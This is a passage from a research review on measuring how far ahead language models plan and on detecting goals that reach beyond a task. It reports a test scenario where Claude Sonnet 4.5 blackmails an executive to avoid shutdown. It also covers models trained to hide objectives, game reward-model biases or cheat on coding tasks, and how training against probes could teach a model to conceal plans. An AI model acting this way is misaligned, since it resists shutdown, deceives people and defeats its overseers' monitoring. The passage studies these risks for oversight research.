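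The labels create a more serious problem because each one stays in force until the agent's next edit. Suppose an agent fixes a bug at step 20 and edits nothing more until step 60. Every activation from step 20 to step 59 then has the label *correct*. A probe at step 25 can predict the label at step 50, apparently 25 steps ahead, just by detecting that the program already works.

Long gaps between edits are common. The median trajectory has two edits, and 38% have fewer than two. For Qwen3.6 on SWE-Bench-Verified, the median is one edit in 39 steps. The look-ahead experiment used longer trajectories, which may have had more edits, but the 25 steps between a probe and its target must still often have contained at most one. Over longer distances, more edits intervene and the current label predicts the future one less well. Label persistence alone could therefore produce an AUC that starts high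 and declines smoothly, even if the agent had no representation of its future edits.

The start of each trajectory adds to the problem because the labels for partial correctness and regression are always *no* before the first edit. The program is unchanged until then, so it cannot fail fewer tests than the original or break a test that the original passed. A probe could therefore beat chance by recognising how close the agent is to its first edit, without any information about what that edit will be. The main experiment gives these early steps extra weight because it leaves out the last 50 steps of every trajectory to keep the same activations at every distance. A trajectory of 56 steps, the median for Laguna on SWE-Bench-Pro, contributes only about its first six.

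Task difficulty could explain the flat part of the curve. An agent is more likely to have fixed an easy bug by step 30, and the program will probably still work at step 60. Information about task difficulty therefore helps a probe at almost any distance, just as information about question difficulty helps a probe predict whether an answer will be correct.

None of the controls they report rules out these explanations. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, but shuffling also removes the connection with task difficulty and the current label. Keeping all attempts at one task on the same side of the train-test split stops a probe from memorising which tasks are easy, but the probe can still learn the general signs of an easy task. The researchers also repeated the experiment for distances up to 15 steps, which let them keep at least 90% of the trajectories. The AUC declined in the same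 way, so leaving out short trajectories did not cause the pattern, but this check doesn't reach 25 steps. Probes for correctness also transferred from one benchmark to the other with only a modest loss, but Silva and colleagues tested this only for the current program. They report no comparison with a predictor that receives the current label, the number of edits so far or the difficulty of the task.

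The published data would allow a stricter test. Each model made up to ten attempts at a task, so a researcher could compare attempts at the same task whose programs are all still failing at a given step. If a probe could tell which of these attempts a later edit will fix, neither the task's difficulty nor the program's current label could explain the result. The researcher could also measure how far ahead the probe predicts by counting edits, so that a long period without changes would not count as foresight.

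Passing that test would show that the activations predict an outcome, but not that they contain a plan. A coding agent's activations could reflect that the task is going well before the agent has settled on any edit. To detect a planned edit, a probe would have to predict something specific about it, such as which file or function the agent will change, when this cannot be inferred from the text so far.

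Silva and colleagues did not run a causal test. They state that their probes do not show that the agent uses the information. They leave it to future work to steer along a probe's direction and measure the effect on the resulting edit.

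## Measuring a model's planning horizon

The planning distances reported so far come from different rules, so they aren't directly comparable. Silva and colleagues used the point where a probe's curve flattened. Ma and Rui looked for the point where their probes did no better than word frequencies. In Claude's couplet, the length of the line set the distance. A developer who wants to report a planning horizon needs one rule, with a stated baseline, margin and unit.

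### Two definitions and an invented example

Suppose a researcher trains one probe for each distance *k* and tests it on new text. Let *A*(*k*) be the probe's accuracy in predicting the token *k* positions ahead, *B*(*k*) the accuracy of a baseline, and *m* a margin set in advance. The decodable horizon is the greatest distance at which the probe beats the baseline by at least that margin:

*H*dec = max { *k* : *A*(*k*) − *B*(*k*) ≥ *m* }

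For the causal horizon, the researcher replaces the present activation with one from a run that produced a different token *k* positions later. *S*(*k*) is how often the output at that distance changes to the other run's token. *C*(*k*) is how often it does so after a control patch, such as an activation from an unrelated text:

*H*causal = max { *k* : *S*(*k*) − *C*(*k*) ≥ *m* }

As with the model that counts in twos, the researcher should also make the model use the original tokens between the patch and the target. This makes the test rather strict, because those tokens may favour the original ending.

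The figures in this table are invented.

| Tokens ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Predictor that sees only the text | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Word frequency | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Patching success | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Control patch | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a margin of 0.03, the decodable horizon against word frequency is 8 tokens, since the probe leads by 0.08 at 8 tokens but only 0.02 at 16. Against the predictor that sees only the text, the horizon is 4 tokens, since the probe leads by 0.07 at 4 but only 0.01 at 8. Patching beats its control easily at 2 tokens but by only 0.01 at 4, so the causal horizon is 2 tokens. The model may hold information about the fourth token without using it, or it may use a copy at a position that was not patched.

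The margin matters almost as much as the baseline. With the text predictor as the baseline, a margin of 0.01 would give a horizon of 8 tokens, and a margin of 0.10 would give 2. The margin should at least exceed the sampling error. With 1,000 test tokens, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 0.20 extends about 0.025 each way, so a lead of 0.03 could be due to chance. Ma and Rui had about 21,000 test tokens in their experiment on ordinary text, which narrowed the interval to roughly 0.005 each way. The invented experiment skips from 4 tokens to 8, so the probe's lead could fall below the margin anywhere in between.

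Taking the greatest distance that passes the test as the planning horizon may overestimate it, because one of many distances may pass by chance. Requiring every shorter distance to pass as well would prevent this, but it would miss real plans. For example, at the newline after a couplet's first line, a model may represent the rhyme eight tokens away but nothing about the fourth word of the second line. It is better to correct for the number of distances tested and report the result at every distance.

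The choice of text predictor needs some care too, because a powerful enough predictor could match any probe. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a bound that makes this precise. They were studying how much interpretability tools help someone predict a model's decisions. Let *Y* be the output to predict, *T* everything known from text, and *W* a reading from inside the model. The best possible accuracy with *W* exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

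√( ½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *T*) )

where *I*(*Y*; *W* | *T*) is the mutual information that remains between the output and the reading once the text is known. For a single known model, the text fixes the activation, so this quantity is zero. No probe can beat an ideal text predictor at any distance. A decodable horizon therefore exists only relative to a text predictor of limited power, and the developer should describe that predictor. A reasonable choice is a network of the same size as the probe, trained on the same examples, that receives ordinary word vectors in place of activations.

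### What makes a reading too long

Predictable text, such as the closing formula of a letter, inflates the decodable horizon if the baseline is too weak to predict it. Researchers can check for this by including texts that break the pattern, such as letters whose writers were asked to close them unusually. If the probe still predicts the usual formula, it has learned how letters generally end.

States that rarely change have a similar effect, as with the 25-step figure for coding agents. In such cases, the baseline should receive the current state as well as the text.

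A powerful probe may compute the answer itself, and a control task can help detect this. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that a probe's loss also depends on how complex its target is, and that in simple controlled settings the loss need not track the true amount of shared information. Horizons for different targets are therefore hard to compare. For example, a probe that chooses among four animals and one that chooses among a whole vocabulary could give different horizons even if the model had prepared both answers equally early.

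Attention can also carry information to a position where no later computation uses it. Ma and Rui offer this as one explanation for why probes do well at the newline in models where patching has almost no effect. They also note that Claude wrote their couplets, and that regularities in its writing could have raised the probes' scores.

Interventions can also overstate the horizon, mainly by damaging the text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* describes a Python task in which the model had to keep only the tuples whose elements are all divisible by a given number. When the model was about to write `==`, features for the later word `for` were active, and subtracting them strongly produced invalid code without the `for`. This met both formal requirements for planning, but the researchers labelled it "can't say" because `for` was already in the prompt. They give the same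 label to steering that produces nonsense, and they leave all such cases out of their counts. The formula for the causal horizon gives some protection because it counts only changes to the predicted token, so a patch that merely breaks the sentence adds nothing to *S*(*k*).

### What makes a reading too short

A probe can fail because it tests for the plan in the wrong form. The Sokoban network stores directions for each square, so a probe for the action at a fixed time could miss most of a route held in memory.

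A measurement can miss planning if it is taken at the wrong layers. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the newline well before layer 30 would reveal almost nothing. Xu and colleagues found that Tele-Lens, their probe for written reasoning, worked best on layers between the middle and the end of the network, so reading only the final layer would have revealed less. They based their analysis of Qwen3-32B on layer 48 of 64.

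Changing too few components at once can also hide a plan. Ma and Rui found no measurable effect from replacing the output of any single attention head at the newline. Replacing the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word still did almost nothing, but replacing the top five switched the rhyme in 46% of continuations. If they had stopped at three heads, they would have concluded that the newline held no usable plan.

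Feature-based methods add further filters. The procedure in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* first keeps a set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original next-token prediction, then discards every feature whose output vector does not point to some later word. A plan that the features represent poorly can be lost at either stage. The procedure also requires that removing a planning feature change the next token. If a model has chosen its final word but would begin the sentence the same way regardless, that choice cannot count as planning until later in the sentence, when it starts to affect the wording.

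A measure of activations does not cover plans that the model has written down. An agent might keep a list of tasks in a file and read one item at a time. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained language models on path-finding problems. Models trained to answer immediately learned to look no more than five steps ahead. Models trained to write out the search learned in 20 training updates to solve problems that needed 20 steps, the most the researchers tried. To measure the horizon of an agent that writes notes, a researcher would also have to intervene on the notes, for example by altering an item in the file and recording which later actions change.

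### A lower bound for one task

If patching changes the output at some distance and the controls are sound, the model can prepare at least that far ahead on that task. A failure at a greater distance shows only that this intervention did not work, so the causal horizon is a lower bound on how far ahead the model can prepare. A poor baseline can make the decodable horizon too long, so it is not a lower bound.

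The bound applies only to the task it was measured on, and other tasks may give very different results. Ma and Rui's probes, for example, gave very different results on prose and couplets. Gemma 2 2B switched between planning and improvisation even from one token to the next within a program.

The measured planning horizon also depends on what the probe predicts. On a simple question, someone using Tele-Lens could report that the same model looks ahead by a few tokens if the probe predicts upcoming words, or by a whole solution if it predicts the final answer.

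The measured planning horizon can change even when the mechanism stays the same, because a longer line of verse puts the rhyme further away. A developer could report the longest horizon found across a large set of tasks, which would be more informative than a value from one task. It would still be a lower bound, since a task outside the set might require planning further ahead.

### Calibration on models with known look-ahead

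Researchers could judge these errors more easily by training models on tasks that require a known amount of look-ahead and checking whether the measure recovers it. They would then apply the measure to new tasks and larger models without readjusting the probe, the choice of layers or the margin.

*The Depth Ceiling* provides tasks that suit the first step. It uses star graphs like those of Bachmann and Nagarajan, with several branches of equal length, but the model has to name only the first node on the correct branch. Nothing near the start distinguishes the branches, so the model has to trace the whole path between the start and the target. Lengthening the branches by one node adds exactly one step to this search. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained each model on graphs of a single branch length, so that it could not learn short searches first and extend them.

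They converted accuracy into a skill score, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. A model has latent planning capacity at depth *d* if, for at least one number of branches *b*,

Skill(*b*, *d*) ≥ τ(*b*)

where *b* is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. The threshold τ is the score needed to reject guessing at a significance level of 0.00001. A model can pass with only slightly better answers than chance, so the resulting depth says little about reliability.

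A transformer with 1.6 million weights learned to search three steps deep. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven when they put examples in the prompt and switched off its hidden reasoning. Language models trained on five-step graphs could handle up to eight steps at test time, but models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. How deep a model can search therefore depends partly on whether it can discover the search method during training.

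The researchers measured these depths from behaviour and did not try to recover them with a probe, though that experiment would be fairly easy to add. In a model that solves five-step graphs, a researcher could test whether a probe recovers every node on the correct branch from the activation just before the answer. A model that was trained on six-step graphs but only guesses would be a good control. It receives the same kind of prompt, so if a probe can recover the whole path from its activations, the probe itself is doing the search.

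The length of the branch does not fully determine how much look-ahead a model needs. With two branches, a model can follow one forwards and choose the other if the first doesn't reach the target. A network could also join neighbouring connections into pairs, then join the pairs, covering eight steps in three rounds. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis examined the small transformer's attention to find which strategy it used. On the four-step graphs it failed to solve, the share of attention on the correct path was close to one divided by the number of branches, for example 0.25 with four. On the solved three-step graphs with at least three branches, the share was substantially higher, and attention moved back from the target as the layers progressed. This is evidence that the model searches step by step. For the larger models, the evidence comes from their mistakes on graphs too deep for them. They usually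 named a node on the correct branch but not the first one, as if the search had started at the target and stopped early.

The causal horizon is also hard to interpret on star graphs, because once a model has written the correct first node, it can look up the rest. Changing its early representation of the fourth node might therefore alter the first node it writes without affecting the fourth. Star graphs are good for checking whether a measure detects look-ahead, but they don't supply a known distance over which the model carries a plan. The sine task of Wu and colleagues comes closer to supplying a known distance, because each stored sine matters for only the next ten positions. Patching the stored value should affect the output at any of those positions where the switch is on, and have no effect at the eleventh. Although the stored value is not a plan, this test would show whether the causal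 measure gives the correct distance.

Researchers have carried out parts of this calibration, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* comes closest. The researchers created two variables with 1,024 possible values each, made the second equal the first with a chosen probability, and attached real activations from a language model to every value. They could then calculate the mutual information exactly and compare it with their estimate. In harder versions, each value had 16 different sets of activations, taken either from prompts that differed by one token or from unrelated prompts. The estimates always ranked the cases correctly and came closer to the true values as the number of codes increased. This is a good check on the estimates of mutual information, but the researchers built the connection between the variables themselves, so the test cannot show that the measure recovers how far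 ahead a model plans.

How far ahead a model is trained to predict is a poor substitute for a known planning horizon. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* compares training distances of 1 and 8 steps on children's stories. Models trained to predict their own next activation made the best long-range predictions, even when they were trained only one step ahead.

*Pando* shows how to compare interpretability tools with a text-only baseline, though it doesn't test look-ahead. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, each copy following a rule that depended on one to four of them. A language model then saw ten of a copy's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. When the copies gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on gradients raised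 prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Reading activations through the model's vocabulary, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues found that most of these readings mainly reflected which information was in the input and showed little about which parts determined the decision. A planning probe could easily have the same fault. The experiment also used a small, favourable setting in which the true rule is known.

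Specially trained models may also be unusually easy to read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave models with about one billion weights harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods for each habit, adjusted so that nearly every model showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a reference model's. Tools for reading activations still worked much better on some of these models than on others. No method always produced the most readable models, but models that learned the habit during a normal stage of training were often harder to read than those that learned it afterwards. New models trained on the outputs of the first ones were generally much harder still to read.

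A measure that detects five steps of planning in a model fine-tuned on star graphs might miss the same five steps in a model that learned to search during ordinary training, so the calibration set should include models that learned the same task in several different ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a test model should also show the trained behaviour reliably and keep its general abilities, and considers whether its written reasoning and activations still look natural. A small transformer that can only search graphs meets only the first of these requirements.

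No published study appears to have completed the whole procedure. *The Depth Ceiling* uses known depths, compares several model sizes and tests at new depths, but it has no internal measure. *Internal Planning in Language Models* has an internal measure and a partial check, but its values can only be compared within one experiment.

### What a developer could claim

In the invented example, a developer could report that replacing the activation at one position changed the second token ahead in 20% of cases on a named set of texts, compared with 2% for a control. If the same method had recovered known planning distances in test models, the developer could also report how often it overestimated or underestimated them. Repeating the test on successive versions of a model, with the same texts and settings, would also be useful. A sharp rise in the causal horizon would be good evidence that the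 new version prepares its output further ahead in that setting. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the plan might have moved to another layer or into the written reasoning.

The developer could not say that the model never plans more than two tokens ahead. Comparisons with another company's model would also be doubtful unless both companies used the same texts and tasks, chose layers by the same rule, and counted distance in words, since models divide text into tokens differently.

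If a model can plan only a few steps ahead internally, it would have to write down any longer plan, where people can read it. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis say that their results lend some support to monitoring written reasoning for this reason, but note that deeper hidden planning remains possible. The support is limited because training on varied problems can extend the horizon. They describe work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps deep after training on a mixture of short and long problems. Ordinary training data also contains problems of many lengths, so the five-step limit in models trained at a single depth may not apply to a model trained more broadly. GPT-5.4 reached seven steps, which suggests that its limit on this task was still modest, but seven is a lower bound and the true limit could be higher.

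A model could also come to hide its plans from the measure unintentionally. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever a probe detects a long plan. The model can lower the penalty by planning less or by representing the same plan in a form the probe cannot read, and training rewards both equally. Choosing the version with the lowest reading from many candidates would have a similar but weaker effect. The results of Szablewski and colleagues make this plausible, because their models behaved alike but differed greatly in how easily tools could read them. However, none of those models was trying to avoid detection, and the experiment did not train against the tools.

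To hide its planning deliberately, a model would have to know or guess how the measure works and be able to control the relevant activations. *Pando* tested a simpler kind of concealment by training models to explain their decisions with a false rule. The gradient-based tools still helped with these models, so learning to give false explanations did not hide the decision from every internal method. Zhong and colleagues did not train any model to defeat those tools.

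A causal measure should be harder to evade than a probe, because a stored plan can change the output only by affecting some later computation. The model could still spread the plan over so many positions that no small patch has much effect. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the measure out of training and by fitting new probes to each version. They can also compare the probes' results with the effects of much larger patches. Suppose that replacing all the activations over a stretch of text changes a distant output, even with the words in between held fixed. If no probe on that stretch predicts the output, the model is using information that the probes do not detect.

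## Detecting representations of what happens after the task

Whatever its planning horizon, a model may have goals about what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls these *beyond-episode goals*. The report examines whether training could produce schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later for themselves or other AI systems. Schemers need beyond-episode goals, so a method for finding such goals could help detect scheming. Carlsmith assumed that developers would not have strong interpretability tools for this purpose.

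### Where an episode ends

Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about results. People often use the word for a natural unit instead, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. A date lies outside Carlsmith's episode if what happens then cannot affect the gradients. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, an episode can last six months at most, and it may be much shorter.

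A model can still learn a goal that extends beyond the task. One trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute windows might learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time, and score just as well. Carlsmith suggests that such goals might arise because limiting a goal in time may take extra work. A model trained to solve maths problems in five minutes might therefore still have the goal of someone solving the problem after the time is up. But he also notes that training penalises a longer-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward. For example, a model that spent its five minutes writing a public letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century would get a low score. This pressure disappears when the model can pursue the later outcome without lowering its score, which is when a detector would be most useful.

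It can be hard to tell where an episode ends. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent chooses once a day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, training should favour taking the point. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a common form of reinforcement learning, learned to take it. Others were trained with Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action. Of five such agents, three learned to take the point, but two gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards on later days.

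Carlsmith's suggested explanation is that an agent that usually gives points away also usually receives 10 points from the day before. It therefore records high rewards on the days when it gives, even though that day's choice did not produce them.

This kind of test can show that a learner benefits later episodes, which matters whatever the cause, but it doesn't show that the learner represents them. According to Carlsmith, the generous agents needed only their estimates of the current day's reward. The experiment also shows why a researcher should examine the training process before describing a goal as beyond-episode. For example, someone who treated each token as an episode would overlook the training pressure to prepare for later tokens.

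### Knowing, predicting and choosing

Suppose an AI office assistant has to file the minutes of a meeting, and the company will retire one of its two filing systems next month. The assistant may know about the retirement. It may also predict that filing the minutes in one system will help keep that system in use, and it may choose a system because of that prediction.

Only the choice would be evidence of a beyond-episode goal, because a competent assistant needs the knowledge and the prediction anyway, for instance to warn its user that a document is about to become unreadable. Even a choice based on a later outcome can be part of the job. If the user asks for minutes that will still be available next year, the assistant should consider which system will still exist then. Developers may also want a model to have a long-term goal, as when they reward it today for decisions they expect to raise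 next year's profit. Researchers therefore have to use a detector on tasks whose instructions give the model no reason to favour the later outcome.

Probes for time mostly provide evidence of what a model knows about time. Gurnee and Tegmark, cited by Arghal and colleagues, found linear representations of time in language models trained on ordinary text. A researcher could train a similar probe to distinguish events before the end of a task from events after it. But the probe would respond to any email that mentioned next month, whether or not the date affected what the assistant did.

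Watching the assistant work shows what it chose but not why. Arghal and colleagues add that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so even a bad result need not reflect its goals.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way of reading activations that comes closer to goals. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change to the residual stream at position *t* affects the final layer at that position and all later ones. They then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

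*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), with *t*′ ≥ *t*

Multiplying an activation by *J*(ℓ) and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Researchers can also swap the parts of an activation that represent two words, leaving the rest unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues used this exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it was completing a couplet that began *The soldier marched into the night*. At the start of the second line, the lens showed *fight*, and the model ended the line with *the coming fight*. Exchanging *fight* for *light* changed the ending to *morning light*. The word before the rhyme also changed, which is evidence of backward planning in a newer Claude model than the one that planned *rabbit*. However, they made the exchange at every position, so this example does not show where the model stored its plan.

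In another experiment, the prompt listed the model's past choices between A and B, said that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching its choice. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as *repeat* after a happy outcome and *switch* after a sad one. Swapping the representations of the two strategies reversed the choice in both directions. This shows that an internal representation of a strategy controlled an action, which a test for goals would also need to show. But the strategy depended on a past outcome, and the prompt had told the model to consider both strategies.

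The result closest to detecting a post-task outcome comes from a test scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. The model reads that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut it down that day. The lens showed *threat*, *survival* and *shutdown* at the shutdown announcement, and *leverage* and *threatening* just before the model's reply. These readings suggest that the model connected its own shutdown with a way to prevent it. But a model that merely understood the story could produce the same readings, since the emails contain both the threat and the means of blackmail.

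The lens also showed words such as *fake* and *fictional*. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, so recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. A researcher would have to remove the directions for *shutdown* and *survival* as well, and see whether the attempts stopped, to find out whether fear of shutdown, or something that functions like it, drove those 13 attempts.

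### A hidden objective that leaves a trace

Researchers can also study models in which they have planted a goal. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and for advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases while concealing this. Marks and colleagues then used it to test whether teams with different levels of access could discover the objective.

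Gurnee and colleagues applied their Jacobian lens to this model at the start of its responses. *Reward* or *bias* appeared among the top 25 words even for unrelated prompts such as *What is 17 times 23?* Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. Neither appeared in the misaligned model when they used an older method, which applies the output step directly to intermediate activations. The Jacobian lens therefore detected a trace of the objective that the older method missed, but it requires access to the model's weights and activations.

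This objective is to please whatever scores the current answer, so it is not a beyond-episode goal. The experiment also only read words from the model's representations. A model could represent *reward* whenever it begins a response without using that representation to choose what to say.

In a second planted case, Gurnee and colleagues examined successive versions of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. It was trained first on documents describing the cheating, then with reinforcement learning on coding problems. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as *fake* and *secretly* were already common in the readings after the document training, and became more common after reinforcement learning. Such readings may partly reflect what a model has read about cheating. Similarly, a detector for long-term goals could respond to a model because it has read a great deal about AI systems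 with such goals.

### Asking another model about the activations

A more flexible approach is to ask questions about activations in ordinary language. In LatentQA, researchers train one language model to answer questions about activations from another. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks so that they could answer questions of many kinds. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with extra training. To give it a recorded activation *v*, the researchers add *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

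*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

The oracle then reads a question about it. Its training included about a million examples, which asked it to answer questions about a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that keep secrets. In one set, each model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, the models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often gave an answer when it had little basis for one.

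An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the original prompt from the activations and relying on that text, a problem known as text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, and proposes better conversational training data, text written by the model under study, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger injected signal. Text inversion is a particular problem for post-task outcomes because the prompt usually mentions them. If a prompt says that a filing system will close next month, an oracle could report the closure without detecting anything about the model's aims.

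Subtracting the original model's activations from a fine-tuned model's on the same prompt may help, because it removes much of what the prompt contributes. Karvonen and colleagues gave this difference to an oracle. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers could typically identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, but it averaged 2 out of 5 on a scale where higher scores required recognising that something was wrong with the model.

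Other recent work concerns errors in the questioning itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed, then repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the answers to reduce any preference for the last option. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle may therefore report that a model has no long-term aim because it cannot describe the aim the model has.

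### How much access to the model helps

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools that need a model's activations with tools that only need to prompt it. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some versions learned the behaviour from demonstrations and others from documents describing it. Further training by one of two methods taught them not to confess, which made 56 models in all. An AI investigator examined each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

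With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied passages and had the target continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The tool requires control over the raw prompt but no access to activations.

The tools that used activations gave smaller and less reliable gains. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. Activation oracles were among the better of these tools, while sparse autoencoders helped little. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes ignored useful evidence from a tool or failed to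 distinguish it from noise.

These results support starting an audit with varied prompts. Internal evidence is still necessary, because the investigator only has to name a behaviour in this benchmark. An investigator could correctly report that a model opposes AI regulation without knowing whether the model acts to bring about some later political outcome or just repeats an opinion. None of these experiments tests whether changing a model's representation of a post-task outcome changes its action.

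### An experiment on one office task

The filing example can provide such a test. The prompt begins with background about two systems, Cedar and Birch, which hold the same number of documents. Next month, after the task is scored, the company will drop whichever system holds fewer. A software update will then make the assistant dependent on Cedar, so the company will replace the assistant if it drops Cedar. An equally good assistant is ready at no extra cost, and all documents will be moved safely. The assistant's task, given after this background, is to write up a meeting and file the minutes. The scorer checks the minutes for accuracy and accepts filing in either system.

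The researcher changes two background facts: which system the assistant will depend on, and whether the company drops the system with fewer documents or the one with more.

| Assistant will depend on | Company drops the system with | Choice that keeps the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Fewer documents | Cedar |
| Cedar | More documents | Birch |
| Birch | Fewer documents | Birch |
| Birch | More documents | Cedar |

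The score is how often the model makes the choice in the last column, averaged over the four versions. A model that always picks Cedar scores 50%, as does one that picks the system mentioned alongside the assistant without working out the consequence. A model that consistently acts to stay in use scores 100%. With 1,000 runs divided equally among the versions, the 95% interval around 50% is about ±3 percentage points, so a score of 56% would be hard to attribute to chance.

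Researchers could tell from the score alone that the later consequence affects the model's choice. They look inside the model to find a representation that they could then search for in ordinary tasks, where they cannot change what happens afterward to see how the model responds.

To find this representation, the researcher records the activation at the end of the background, before the model has read its task. A separate linear probe for each of the two facts would test whether the model represents it. A third linear probe would predict which system keeps the assistant in use. Neither fact alone is enough for this prediction, and a linear probe cannot combine two facts that the model stores separately. If this third probe succeeds, including on new wordings, the model has probably already combined the facts.

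The researcher then changes only the part of the activation that carries this prediction. Let *h* be the activation in one run, *s* the activation in a matched run where the other system would keep the assistant, and *p* the probe's direction, scaled to length one. The new activation is

*h*′ = *h* + (*s* · *p* − *h* · *p*) *p*

If the model now files the minutes in the other system, and random patches of the same size don't have this effect, the altered prediction has influenced its choice. The patch can't simply have inserted a decision to write *Cedar* or *Birch*, because the model had not yet read that it would have to file anything. But the model could still attend to the original facts, so if a single patch does nothing, the researcher should repeat it at several positions and layers.

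Testing the method on two models with a known difference would show whether it works. Both start from the same model and train on the same office tasks. The negative control's reward depends only on the minutes, while the positive control's also depends on whether the assistant remains in use in a simulated following month. The method should show that the predicted consequence drives the positive control's choices but not the negative control's, even though both models can answer questions about what will happen next month.

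The positive control's training extends the episode into the following month, so its goal is not quite a beyond-episode goal under Carlsmith's definition. This control can show that the method detects a motive about that month, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The researcher should create several positive controls by different methods, since Sheshadri and colleagues found behaviours much easier to uncover in models trained on documents than in those trained on demonstrations. Another control could be a model trained on many documents about an AI system that tries to stay in use, but never rewarded for doing so itself. This would show whether the detector responds to the topic or to the motive.

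A positive result would need one more check, because the model might favour any choice that keeps existing equipment in service, not its own survival in particular. Replacing the assistant in the background with a badge printer would test this. If the model favours keeping the printer just as strongly, its choices may still depend on what happens after the task, but it would be wrong to call this self-preservation.

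Holding the reward fixed also avoids a problem with offering the model a trade. Carlsmith suggests that, before a model understands that it is in training, developers could offer it fewer gold coins now for more later, and then train it not to accept. A model that understands its situation might decline the trade to hide its goal. In the filing task, acting on the goal doesn't reduce the reward, but a model that suspects a test could still pretend to be indifferent. The researcher could therefore repeat the experiment after removing the model's representations of being tested, as Gurnee and colleagues did in the blackmail scenario.

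### Why finding nothing proves little

A model could score 50% on the filing task and still have a long-term goal, because one set of minutes might be too trivial to activate it. A goal about political power, for example, would be unlikely to influence a choice between filing systems. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours that may likewise appear only in particular contexts. Testing more tasks helps, but nobody can list every situation where an unknown goal might matter.

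The weights can also contain information that is absent from the activations on a given prompt, or hard to recover from them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training facts about invented people into several models. When the prompt gave only a person's name, oracles recovered facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% of the time for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The open models answered more than 80% of direct, open-ended questions correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. So when an oracle fails to recover a fact or a goal from the activations, the weights may still contain it.

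A goal may also be active in a form that the method does not detect. The standard Jacobian lens has one direction for each token, so it can miss a goal that takes several words to express. It also misses some information that the model is using. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage that called for the past tense, it used the correct tense, but *past* did not appear in the lens. The word appeared only when the model was asked when the events had taken place.

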